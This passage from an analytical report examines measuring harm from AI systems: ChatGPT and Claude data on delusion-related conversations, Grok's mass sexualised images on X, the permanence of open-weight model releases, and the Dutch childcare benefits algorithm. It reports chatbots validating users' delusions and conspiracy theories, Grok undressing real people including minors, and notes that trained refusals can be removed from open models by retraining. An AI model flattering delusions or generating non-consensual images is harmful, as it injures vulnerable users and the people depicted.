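0.75 × 0.06% + 0.025% ≈ 0.07%

Of the 560,000 people it flags, 200,000 have no such signs, and it misses 120,000 who do. The real total is 480,000, and the estimate is close only because these errors partly cancel out. OpenAI did not publish the error rates needed to correct its figure.

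A weekly rate also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. If the same 560,000 people show signs of psychosis or mania every week, the annual total is 560,000, but if they are different people each week, it is 29 million. The actual total must be somewhere in between. A total near the low end would call for long-term care for a fairly small group, while one near the high end would call for early warning for a very large one.

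When OpenAI published the figures, it also estimated that an update to GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, had reduced the rate of inadequate responses in challenging mental health conversations by 65%. On a test of more than 1,000 such conversations, 92% of the new version's responses met OpenAI's standards, compared with 27% for the previous version of GPT-5. But the company chose those conversations because they were hard, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* cautions that the error rates don't represent average use. Without the rate before the update, readers can't tell from the 65% reduction how many inadequate responses remain. The reduction also covers only the model's responses, so it doesn't show what happened to the people who read them.

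### Evidence from Claude

The best public data on another chatbot come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. The researchers looked for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, with moral judgements that weren't really the user's own, or with actions that went against the user's values. One AI model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

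The most common severe risk was that of distorting a user's view of reality, found in 0.076% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 1,140. In one group of these, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of surveillance and persecution, treating technical glitches and coincidences as proof. Risks of all kinds were concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

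Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, but they also searched for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, for example by acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had validated. In 0.018%, a user had acted in a way that didn't fit their own values, such as sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. They consider these rates a lower bound, because people who come to harm may never return to mention it. The worst outcomes are therefore probably the least likely to appear in the data.

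The ratings are approximate. The AI's rating was within one level of a human's in more than 95% of test cases, but on a four-level scale, a one-level error can mean confusing severe with moderate. The initial filter also missed slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations.

Moderate and severe risks appeared to increase between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. This trend comes from a separate set of conversations on which users chose to give feedback, so it may reflect a change in who gave feedback. The increase coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to them. They also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. OpenAI had added this kind of rating to GPT-4o's training, which makes user satisfaction a particularly unsafe measure of whether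 a chatbot has recovered.

### Prevalence and causation

Some ChatGPT users could show signs of psychosis even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone's mind, because some people in any population of 800 million will be psychotic in a given week. People in a crisis may also use a chatbot more, for instance when nobody else is awake, which would raise the rate without the chatbot causing any cases. The chatbot may still deepen some people's delusions and calm others down, and a rate of 0.07% is compatible with almost any mixture of these effects.

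Hurricane researchers can estimate how many deaths to expect without a storm, but nobody has measured how often the same ChatGPT users would experience psychosis without it. The rate in the general population is a poor substitute because people who choose to use a chatbot may differ from those who don't.

The April 2025 update was a rare chance for a better comparison, because OpenAI moved everybody to a more sycophantic model within about a day and moved them back a few days later. The company could apply the same detection system to conversations from the weeks before, during and after the update to see whether signs of delusion became more common. It could also compare users in the trial before launch with those who still had the earlier version. OpenAI's account included neither comparison. Even a good comparison would miss later harm, such as a relapse in June after someone stopped taking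 medication in April.

Prevalence figures can't show whether a chatbot harmed a particular person, just as an excess death count can't identify which people a storm killed. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder, who alleges that ChatGPT worsened his existing delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. The court has to decide what would have happened to him without the chatbot.

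### Standing conditions and tolerances

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested a set of reporting criteria on ten incidents and found that psychological harm from chatbots didn't fit the usual pattern, in which something happens, someone reports it and the incident ends. They call it a standing condition, a continuing harm across a population that has no clear start, end or single incident. A rule that required a report whenever harm was present would apply every day and people would soon ignore it, while a rule that required one sufficiently severe incident might never apply.

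They propose instead that a regulator set a tolerance for the harm and watch for unusual changes in its rate, severity or distribution. Banks already do something similar with fraud. They expect some losses, compare them with a baseline and escalate when they exceed a set tolerance. The Bank of England requires firms to set "impact tolerances", which define the point at which a disruption to their services becomes intolerable.

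Companies need to agree on what they are counting before anyone can set a tolerance for harm from chatbots. Gomez and colleagues point to Basel II, a set of international banking rules, under which tolerance monitoring became possible only once banks had agreed on categories of loss and reported them consistently. AI companies have no such agreement. OpenAI's 0.07% is the share of users who showed signs of an emergency, while the 0.076% for Claude is the share of conversations that might mislead someone, so the two figures are not comparable. Even Gomez and colleagues describe the 0.07% as including suicidal thoughts, which OpenAI reported separately.

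The second step is continuous measurement. The published figures for ChatGPT and Claude are snapshots, and OpenAI warns that its later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones. If users are independent, random variation would change a weekly count of 560,000 by only about √560,000 ≈ 750. Changes to the detection system matter far more. In the invented example above, if the share of users wrongly flagged rose from 0.025% to 0.03%, the count would increase by 40,000 although no user had changed. A company can guard against this by running the old and new systems on the same conversations for a few weeks.

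It makes sense to set thresholds only after that. Gomez and colleagues suggest three kinds: a sudden spike above the baseline, a sustained increase over a defined period, and a fixed level for a particular category of harm. A spike alarm alone would miss slow growth. A rate that rises by 2% a month grows by about 6% a quarter, so it never triggers an alarm set at 10% a quarter, yet it doubles in three years.

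A threshold for the rate can also miss growth in the number of people affected, which is

people affected = rate × number of users

An estimated 0.07% of 800 million weekly users is 560,000 people. Suppose the rate falls to 0.05% while weekly users grow to 1.2 billion. The company has cut its rate by more than a quarter and would meet a target of, say, 0.06%, but 600,000 people are now affected. To keep the number at 560,000, it would have to bring the rate below 0.047%.

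A limit on the number alone would have the opposite fault, because a company could breach it by attracting users from a more harmful competitor. It seems best to publish both, since the rate is more useful for judging the product and the number is more useful for planning the care people will need.

### Objections to tolerances

Gomez and colleagues worry that developers will set their own baselines if nobody else does. A company would have an interest in choosing a bad period as its baseline. For example, if the increase in the Claude data is real, a baseline from late 2025 would include it, and a later return to the 2024 level would look like an achievement. A regulator could ask for older conversations to be measured with the current system, if the company had kept them and users' privacy allowed it.

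Even an accurate baseline can make existing harm seem normal. If the rate of suspected psychosis stays at 0.07% for years, it will never count as an abnormal change. The comparison with banking is weakest here, because a bank can often refund a fraud victim and a disrupted payment service eventually works again, but nobody can bring back a person who has died. A tolerance therefore seems reasonable for signs of distress or for a model's inadequate responses, as long as it becomes stricter over time. Staying within that tolerance would be a poor reason not to investigate an individual death.

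Who is affected can also change while the total stays the same. Suppose 5% of the 560,000 users are children, and a year later 10% are. The number of children doubles from 28,000 to 56,000, but the overall rate doesn't change. The proposal therefore covers the distribution of harm as well as its rate. Gomez and colleagues would also treat the same content as more severe when it reaches a vulnerable person, such as a user with existing psychosis. They note that developers already try to detect age and mental health risks but don't use the results to assess the severity of incidents.

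Tolerances for signs of psychosis among users might not have caught the GPT-4o update much faster, because those signs could take weeks to increase and OpenAI had withdrawn the update by then. A tolerance for the model's behaviour, such as the share of answers that endorse a delusion, could have been exceeded on the first day. OpenAI had no such measure among its launch tests in April 2025, and said afterwards that it was adding one for sycophancy.

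The hardest practical problem is that nobody has both users' conversations and their health outcomes. Gomez and colleagues argue that reporting should be mandatory because developers see the danger first but have the least incentive to report it. Prevalence reports alone would not show what caused the harm. Linking conversations to medical records would help, but it would expose some of the most private things people write, and many users would reasonably refuse.

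Researchers could start some studies without the companies' help. Hospitals could ask patients admitted with a first psychosis how they had used chatbots in the preceding months, and ask similar patients admitted for other reasons the same questions. Heavier use in the first group would be evidence of a link, though the illness might have led people to talk to a chatbot more. To find out which came first, researchers would need the dates of the conversations, which patients could choose to share from their own accounts.

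## Copies that cannot be recalled: Grok images and open model weights

OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o because it held the only copy of the model. Once other people have copies of a model or its outputs, fixing the source does not remove them. At the turn of 2026, the chatbot Grok posted millions of sexualised images on the social network X, where anyone could save them. Developers also lose control of copies when they publish a model's weights, the trained numbers that make the model work.

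### Grok's images on X

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owns X. On 29 December 2025, X users received a feature that altered photos of real people on request, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, reprinted from The Independent. A user could ask Grok to put a woman in a bikini, and Grok's public account would post the result, so nobody could check the image before it was published.

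Demand surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reports that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

X limited image creation to paying users on 8 or 9 January (accounts differ, perhaps because of time zones). On 14 January, it blocked edits that undress real people. The time to stop generation was therefore 16 days from the feature's launch, though generation stopped only partly and only on X. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikini images but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's own app and website still let users make sexual images in private.

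A performance curve for X would have shown no drop. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

### How many images there were

Three groups analysed the images independently. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) came out on 5 January, while the number of images was still growing. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, published estimates of the total on 22 January. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes the CCDH's method, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the sample counts.

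| Source | Images examined | Method | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000, up to early January | Analysis of images and 50,000 user requests | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| New York Times | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | One AI model found women, another found sexual content, and people checked a selection | At least 41%, or 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days |
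| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to about 9 January | AI tool, scaled up to 4.6 million images | 65%, or 3.0 million sexualised images in eleven days |

The newspaper's estimate of 1.8 million and the CCDH's of 3.0 million differ mostly because they counted different things. The CCDH included men and children and covered a slightly longer period. Its figure for women alone was almost two million, close to the newspaper's. Sampling error is too small to explain the gap. With 20,000 images in the sample, the margin of error on the CCDH's 65% is about 0.7 percentage points, or some 30,000 images.

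The estimate for children is less certain. The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, and each represents about 230 on X, which gives the widely quoted total of 23,000. Random variation alone means the true number could be from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about people's ages add further uncertainty.

None of these totals shows how many images lacked consent. The CCDH did not examine the requests, so its three million images include those of invented people and of any adults who asked for a bikini picture of themselves. The number of victims is also unknown, because one woman can appear in a hundred images. Researchers counted both videos and people for Mr. Deepfakes, formerly one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos. At its peak in 2023, it hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, about 11 per person. Regulators need a count of the people depicted if they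 want to know how many need help.

Gomez and colleagues, who argue for assessing many small harms such as these images together, cite a peak of about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. That is lower than the average of more than 11,000 sexualised images an hour implied by the CCDH's total, probably because their figure is based on a narrower definition or dates from before the real peak.

### Time to removal

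X blocked the undressing of real people on 14 January, but this did not remove existing images. The next day, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still on X, Engadget reported. That is about 29 images, or some 6,800 if the sample was representative. The CCDH also found that anyone with the direct web address could still open some images from removed posts.

The problem lasted for months. In June 2026, reporters at WIRED magazine found that Grok was still hosting sexual deepfakes of famous women, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). xAI then removed the links the reporters had found, but there may have been others they missed.

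A single figure for removal time would hide this tail. Suppose a platform removes 70% of the images after five days and the other 30% after 165 days. The median is five days, but the mean is 53 days, and the slower 30% account for 93% of the total time images spend online. A platform should therefore publish the share of images still reachable after a day, a week and six months, and count an image as removed only when its direct address no longer works.

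How long an image stays online doesn't measure how much harm it does, because a post usually gets most of its views early. Removing it after two weeks may prevent few views. Removal stops new viewers from finding the image there, but it cannot erase earlier viewers' memories of it or the copies they saved.

Those saved copies can come back. The CCDH measured which images stayed up, and WIRED found images that were still there or had been made since. Neither result gives a rate at which people reposted images after X had removed them. The rate matters because it sets a floor under the number online:

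copies online = new copies per day × days each copy stays up

Suppose 60 people have saved a picture and each reposts it once every 30 days on average, adding two copies a day. If the platform takes two days to remove each copy, an average of four are online at any given time. Halving the removal time reduces this to two, but the number reaches zero only if the reposting stops or the platform blocks it. Platforms can block some reposts by storing a digital fingerprint of each removed image and rejecting uploads that match. This doesn't help in private chats or on sites that don't check the fingerprints.

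### The regulatory response

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) welcomed the new restrictions but kept the case open to find out what had gone wrong. India, Malaysia and the United States also started investigations, and several countries banned Grok, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026).

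Nearly eleven months later, Ofcom had not announced even a provisional finding. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says the regulator narrowed the case on 14 October to X's duties on illegal content and planned a further update before the end of the year. Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to take proportionate steps to prevent people from encountering illegal content and to minimise how long it stays up. But Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* points out that Ofcom cannot investigate the standalone Grok service for generating illegal images, because the Act doesn't cover it. X's January restrictions did not apply to the standalone app and website either.

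The EU's investigation, which began on 26 January, concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026), the legal scholar Vergnolle argues that X did not. EU law requires large platforms to assess their own risks every year, but none of X's three reports mentioned Grok as a risk. In one of them, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission had not reached a decision by early December.

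An EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect on 2 December 2026. Providers may sell an AI system in the EU only if it has adequate safeguards against making nudified images (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). Preventing these images is the right approach because the harm cannot be undone, but on 3 December nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still reachable in the EU (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026). In the week before the ban, 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing it (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026).

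A rule about safeguards also depends on the provider controlling the model. Someone who runs an image model on their own computer can switch the safeguards off, and a developer that has published the weights cannot switch them back on.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* describes a language model as "an enormous collection of numbers". Most leading American developers keep these numbers on their own servers and let people send requests to the model. This lets the developer watch for misuse, close an account, correct a fault for everyone at once, or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the numbers and run them elsewhere, and so gives up these powers over the downloaded copies.

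The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026. They take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, a trade publication. They fit on a single hard drive and can be downloaded in a little over three hours at one gigabit per second. Even the next morning, Moonshot could have deleted its own copy and asked websites to delete theirs, but it could not have deleted copies on private machines with no internet connection. Few people own hardware that can run a model of this size at a useful speed. This limits misuse for a while, but companies, governments and criminal groups can buy or rent the machines, and computing tends to get cheaper.

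Gomez and colleagues suggest checking irreversibility in four successive layers, asking whether anyone can contain the harm, regain control, restore the technical state, and restore the state of society. Published model weights do worse than Grok's images on the first three.

| Layer | Grok's images | Published weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Containment | Partial: X blocked most undressing after 16 days, but Grok's app and website continued | None after others have downloaded them |
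| Control | X controls its own site, but not saved copies | The developer controls only the version it hosts |
| Technical state | X can delete files it finds | A corrected version does not replace the old one |
| Society | Viewers cannot unsee an image | Depends on how well society adapts to the capability |

An image is also a finished product, whereas a model can keep producing new harm or benefits for as long as anyone runs it.

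### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the durability of safeguards

If a developer can't control a model after release, it can try to make the model safer beforehand. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to Kimi K3. The company launched it on 23 October 2026 after removing cyberattack material from its training. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%. The weights became public on 4 November, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

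Filtering raised the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. Its score still rose by 48 points over the previous model's, when it would have risen by 57.5 without filtering, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the increase. The reduction is probably modest because hacking relies so much on ordinary programming. A model that can find and repair a fault in a program already has much of what it needs to exploit one, and no developer wants to remove that ability.

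How long a safeguard lasts after release depends on where the developer adds it. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and anyone who runs the model themselves can leave them out. Others are refusals that the developer trains into the finished model. The model still has the dangerous ability, and a little further training on examples of obedience can remove the refusals. When a developer filters the training data, the ability never fully forms, so an attacker has to teach it to the model, which takes suitable data, computing power and some skill.

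Research from 2025 and 2026 broadly supports this ranking. Trained refusals have generally been easy to remove from open-weight models. Filtering has held up better against retraining, but not indefinitely, and a filtered model can still use dangerous material pasted into its instructions. Most of the encouraging results concern specialised knowledge, such as dangerous biology, which is easier to separate from other knowledge than hacking is. An attacker with Kimi K3.1 Pro may not need to restore any capabilities, since a model that passes 81% of a hacking test is already useful.

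Some open models can be misused without any tampering. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were released. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, its safeguards did not stop it from writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) or helping with attacks, but it was much weaker at hacking than the best American models. Its release could therefore add less harm than the missing safeguards might imply.

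### The benefits of open weights

Researchers who study how a model works internally need its weights, because they have to inspect and change them. They also need a fixed version so that others can repeat their experiments, and a hosted model may change or disappear. Even the evidence on how easily safeguards can be removed depends on researchers being free to modify models.

Open weights also help defenders. A bank can search its own software for flaws without sending the code to another company. A hospital can store patients' records on its own machines and keep working through an outage like ChatGPT's in June 2025. Irreversibility is an advantage here because no supplier can withdraw the model, raise its price or replace it with a worse one.

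These benefits complicate the case for filtering, because attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws. Moonshot's filtering therefore made the model slightly worse for both. A determined attacker may retrain the model, while a small company's security team will probably use it as it comes. If so, the filter hurts defenders more. Filtering still makes sense if most of the danger comes from attackers who lack the skill to retrain the model. That is plausible, but nobody outside Moonshot can tell from the two test scores.

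### Option value

Developers deciding whether to publish weights face uncertainty, and publishing cannot be undone. Two economics papers from 1974 analysed decisions of this kind and are an early source of Sunstein's idea of irreversibility as a lost option. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, considers whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be if preserved. If the area is preserved this year, people can still choose to develop it next year, when they may know more, but developing it now ends the choice. The extra value of keeping the choice open is called option value, and it exists even for someone who doesn't mind risk and cares only about the average result.

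Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. He showed that people who replace an uncertain future with its average will choose the irreversible action too often.

In an invented example, publishing a model's weights brings a gain of 10 if the model is safe and a loss of 60 if it is dangerous. The chance that it is dangerous is 10%. The developer can publish now, or accept a loss of 1 to wait, learn whether the model is safe, and publish only if it is.

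| Choice | Result if safe (90%) | Result if dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish now | 10 | −60 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3 |
| Wait and learn | 9 | −1 | 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 1 = 8 |
| Publish now, if withdrawal were possible | 10 | −5 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 |

A developer who looks only at the first row sees a positive number and publishes, which is Henry's mistake, because waiting is worth 5 more. In the last row, the developer can withdraw a dangerous model after losing only 5, so publishing now is worth 8.5, slightly more than waiting. The gain, the probability of danger and the loss from waiting are the same in every row, so reversibility alone changes the choice. Learning in advance whether the model is dangerous avoids an average loss of 6 when the release is permanent, but only 0.5 when the developer can undo it, which is less than the 1 lost by waiting.

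Publishing now is the better choice only if the loss before withdrawal stays below 10. Grok's image feature shows how that loss can be underestimated. The release looked reversible because X could restrict the feature at any time, but by the time it did, Grok had posted millions of images, and X could not recall the copies people had saved. Whether a product is reversible depends on its lasting effects as well as on whether it can be shut off.

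### When waiting is the wrong choice

The example assumes that waiting reveals the truth, and real tests are less reliable. If testing detects a dangerous model with probability d and never raises a false alarm, waiting is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × (1 − d) × 60 − 1 = 2 + 6d

If a test catches half of all dangerous models, waiting has a value of 5, which is still better than publishing now. A test that catches fewer than one in six does not justify the delay. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use. False alarms also reduce the value of waiting, because they keep safe models from people who would benefit.

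For waiting to help, what the developer learns must also be able to change its decision. The British and American institutes had little time with Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model launched on 16 July and that Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Moonshot went ahead with the release. It may have had good reasons, including the gap in capability between its model and the best American ones. But if no result would have stopped the company, waiting was worth only 2 in the example's terms, less than publishing immediately.

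A common objection is that a rival will publish something similar anyway. Suppose the chance of this is q, and that the rival's model would bring the same gains and losses. The developer's decision then matters only if no rival publishes, so the average saving from learning the truth falls from 6 to 6 × (1 − q). Waiting is still the better choice unless q is above five in six. That is a high threshold, and developers have an obvious interest in believing that q exceeds it. If each developer publishes because it expects the others to, the expectation becomes self-fulfilling. The objection is weakest for whichever developer is ahead. Raschka reports that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on a general capability index, though an open rival may have matched it at hacking.

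Delay can also cause irreversible harm. Patients could die if a hospital is attacked through a flaw that an open model would have found. In the example, waiting stops being worthwhile once the loss from delay is more than 6 instead of 1. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning still applies, but both choices now involve a permanent loss, and the developer has to compare the two. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments, which can entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

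A developer can more easily delay releasing a model's weights if it offers the model as a hosted service first. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and for 12 days people could use the model while the company could still withdraw it. Twelve days is too short to reveal a latent harm, however, and a hosted trial does not show how the model behaves after someone has retrained it. To find that out before publishing the weights, a developer would have to give them to a few trusted outside teams and ask those teams to undo the safeguards.

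## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: harm recognised years later

When the Dutch state stopped parents' childcare benefit or demanded years of it back, each family saw only its own letter, whereas a woman whose photo Grok altered could at least see the result on X. The state took years to recognise that it had wronged many thousands of parents, and by then some had lost their homes or were living apart from their children. A recovery metric that starts counting at official recognition misses most of this harm.

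### How the model chose claims

Parents in the Netherlands can claim a monthly benefit towards childcare and pay the rest of the bill themselves. From April 2013 to November 2019, Toeslagen, the tax authority's benefits office, used a self-learning risk model to select new or changed claims for staff to check. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, explains how the model worked.

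Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect claims to find statistical links between errors and indicators such as income, benefit debts, the number of children and the distance between home and childcare. Every month the model scored all pending claims from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2. Staff checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for, without knowing the scores or why the claims had been selected. The office held back the new payment or increase during the check, which could take months for a new claim.

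One indicator was whether the claimant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. The office removed this indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors. In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority ruled that using the indicator had been unlawful and discriminatory.

The model later learned from claims it had selected itself. This can entrench early mistakes, because a model that sends staff mostly to one group gets little data on errors elsewhere. The office also assessed some randomly chosen claims, which reduces the problem if there are enough of them.

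### Strict law and official conduct

Staff, not the model, made every decision to stop a benefit, as the ministry stressed in the Ministerie van Financiën's second *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), sent twelve days after the first. A check could ruin a family because, until October 2019, staff could treat the whole claim as unjustified if a parent had failed to pay even a small part of their own share. A parent who received €10,000 and fell €200 short might have to repay the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until it changed course that month.

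Officials made things worse by losing documents and then cutting the benefit for lack of proof. They also labelled some debts the result of "intent or gross negligence", often on little evidence or just because the sum was large. Parents whose debts had this label could not get a personal payment plan, and some fell below the subsistence level.

Many parents got into trouble without the model being involved. A separate fraud team investigated childcare organisations and passed on the names of parents who used them. Staff also put people on a watch list by hand, which meant a manual check of every later claim. The number of victims therefore includes people the model did not harm. If the office had reclaimed only the missing €200, the same model would mostly have caused delays and annoyance. But it did direct harsh enforcement towards people who were least able to recover from a mistake. Among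 the 1,000 highest scores in one month of 2019, single parents, people without Dutch nationality and families on less than €20,000 a year were over-represented. The ministry attributed part of this to poorer families receiving larger benefits, but could not rule out bias.

### From the first doubts to recognition

| Date | Event | Time since the model's first use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2013 | The office starts using the model | – |
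| 2013 | The deputy national ombudsman questions the nationality indicator | Less than a year |
| August 2017 | The National Ombudsman criticises the office's treatment of about 230 families | 4 years 4 months |
| November 2019 | The office stops using the model | 6 years 7 months |
| July 2020 | The data protection authority finds discrimination, and the office formally retires the model | 7 years 3 months |
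| December 2020 | A parliamentary inquiry calls the treatment of parents an "unprecedented injustice" | 7 years 8 months |

The detection delay was less than a year or nearly eight years, depending on whose recognition of the harm counts, and it was longer for families who were subject to the strict rules before 2013. By comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic took weeks or months to find and disclose what their agents had done to outsiders.

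The deputy ombudsman had doubts early but could not change the model. After hearing the office's explanation, he concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory by design but could be in practice. The office could have checked this by counting whom the model selected. It reviewed the model's technical performance and financial yield, but did not properly examine the people being scored until late 2019, when one month of data was enough to show the pattern. The office stopped using the model because it needed the staff to deal with a growing backlog of objections and complaints, not because it recognised the harm.

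### How many parents and children

By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and the state had recognised 43,753 as victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's progress report *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The true number may be much lower. Sources told the newspaper NRC that the state had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents, according to Hart van Nederland's summary of NRC's investigation, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). That would leave fewer than 24,000 victims, plus any who never applied.

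Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, estimated that 1,675 children of known victims were placed in foster care or elsewhere outside the home between 2015 and 2021. At the end of 2021, 555 were still living outside the home. An earlier estimate, covering the period up to 2020, was 1,115. The figure rose because it covered another year and because more parents had come forward, so it partly reflects how many victims the state had found.

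These figures show that families affected by the scandal also had children placed in care, but not that the scandal caused the placements. In November 2022, Statistics Netherlands compared victims with similar families and found no evidence that the scandal had made child protection measures more likely. Such a comparison can miss a small effect. If both groups had about 1,675 placements, the random error in the difference would be roughly √(1,675 + 1,675) ≈ 58 children, so the comparison could miss 50 placements caused by the scandal. The comparison group may also have included victims who had not yet applied.

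*Erfenis van onrecht* (2025), a report by the government committee Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, took a different approach, relying on interviews and case files. Statistics Netherlands had chosen not to make data available to the committee, according to the report's annexes, *Bijlagen Erfenis van onrecht* (2025). In a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, a member cited the committee's view that many of the placements could have been avoided. That view does not contradict the statistics, because better help might have prevented a placement whatever had caused the family's problems.

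### Two curves for the same years

If the benefits office had drawn a resilience curve of the share of selected claims that its staff checked on time, the curve would have stayed near 100%. The office set the number of checks each month to match the staff available, so the curve could not have shown an overload.

In an invented example, a family receives its first bad letter in January 2014 and then lives on 60% of its normal income. It loses its home in 2015, and a child goes into foster care in 2016. The state recognises the scandal in January 2021 and decides the family's case in July 2024.

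| Clock starts | Time to decision | Accumulated loss of income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First bad letter | 10.5 years | 4.2 years' income |
| Official recognition | 3.5 years | 1.4 years' income |

Measuring from when the harm was recognised leaves out two thirds of the time and income lost, as well as the loss of the home and the child's removal. It also lowers the baseline, so a rise in income from 60% to 75% of the original level looks like a 25% gain, although the family's income is still 25% below where it started.

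The compensation scheme rightly measures distress from the first negative notice, paying €500 for every half-year until the decision in the parent's case. The hypothetical family would get €10,500 for 21 half-years, instead of €3,500 for the seven since recognition. The rate is still less than €3 a day, and it is the same whether a family lost a holiday or a child. About 60% of recognised parents received the scheme's €30,000 minimum, so for many of them the length of the ordeal did not affect the total.

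### What money restores

| Loss | What the state can restore | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit and income | The money, with compensation | Years of going without |
| Debts | A clean slate | The stress, and choices made under it |
| A home | Another home, or help towards one | The old home and neighbourhood |
| Education or a career | Lost earnings, help with student debt | Opportunities that came at a certain age |
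| Life with a child | The child's return, and counselling | The years apart |

Debts have been among the easier losses to repair. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of official answers to members' questions, reports that 99% of parents with public debts had received help. By the end of 2025, the whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion, including just over €1.7 billion in basic compensation.

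Claims for further losses are moving more slowly. By March 2026, about 19,000 parents had applied and 3,300 had completed the process. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported in September that one route was handling about 300 claims a month and needed to handle at least 675 to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. At 300 a month, that would take until about August 2029.

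Time with a child is the clearest permanent loss. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) features a couple whose daughters, aged 12 and 13, had recently come home from a foster family. It also reports that the government had for now dropped a promised reassessment of all the placement files. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026) reports that a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one victim. The ruling, published in November 2026, may help some children get compensation of their own.

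The Dutch government accepts that for some parents and children no amount of money can fully make up for its mistakes. When members of parliament asked how many people had received enough help to get on with their lives, the ministry said it could not give a number.

### Audits, appeals and follow-up

A benefits office could have found the harm earlier by auditing a random sample of its decisions. If 1% of decisions are seriously wrong, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of containing at least one:

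1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.95

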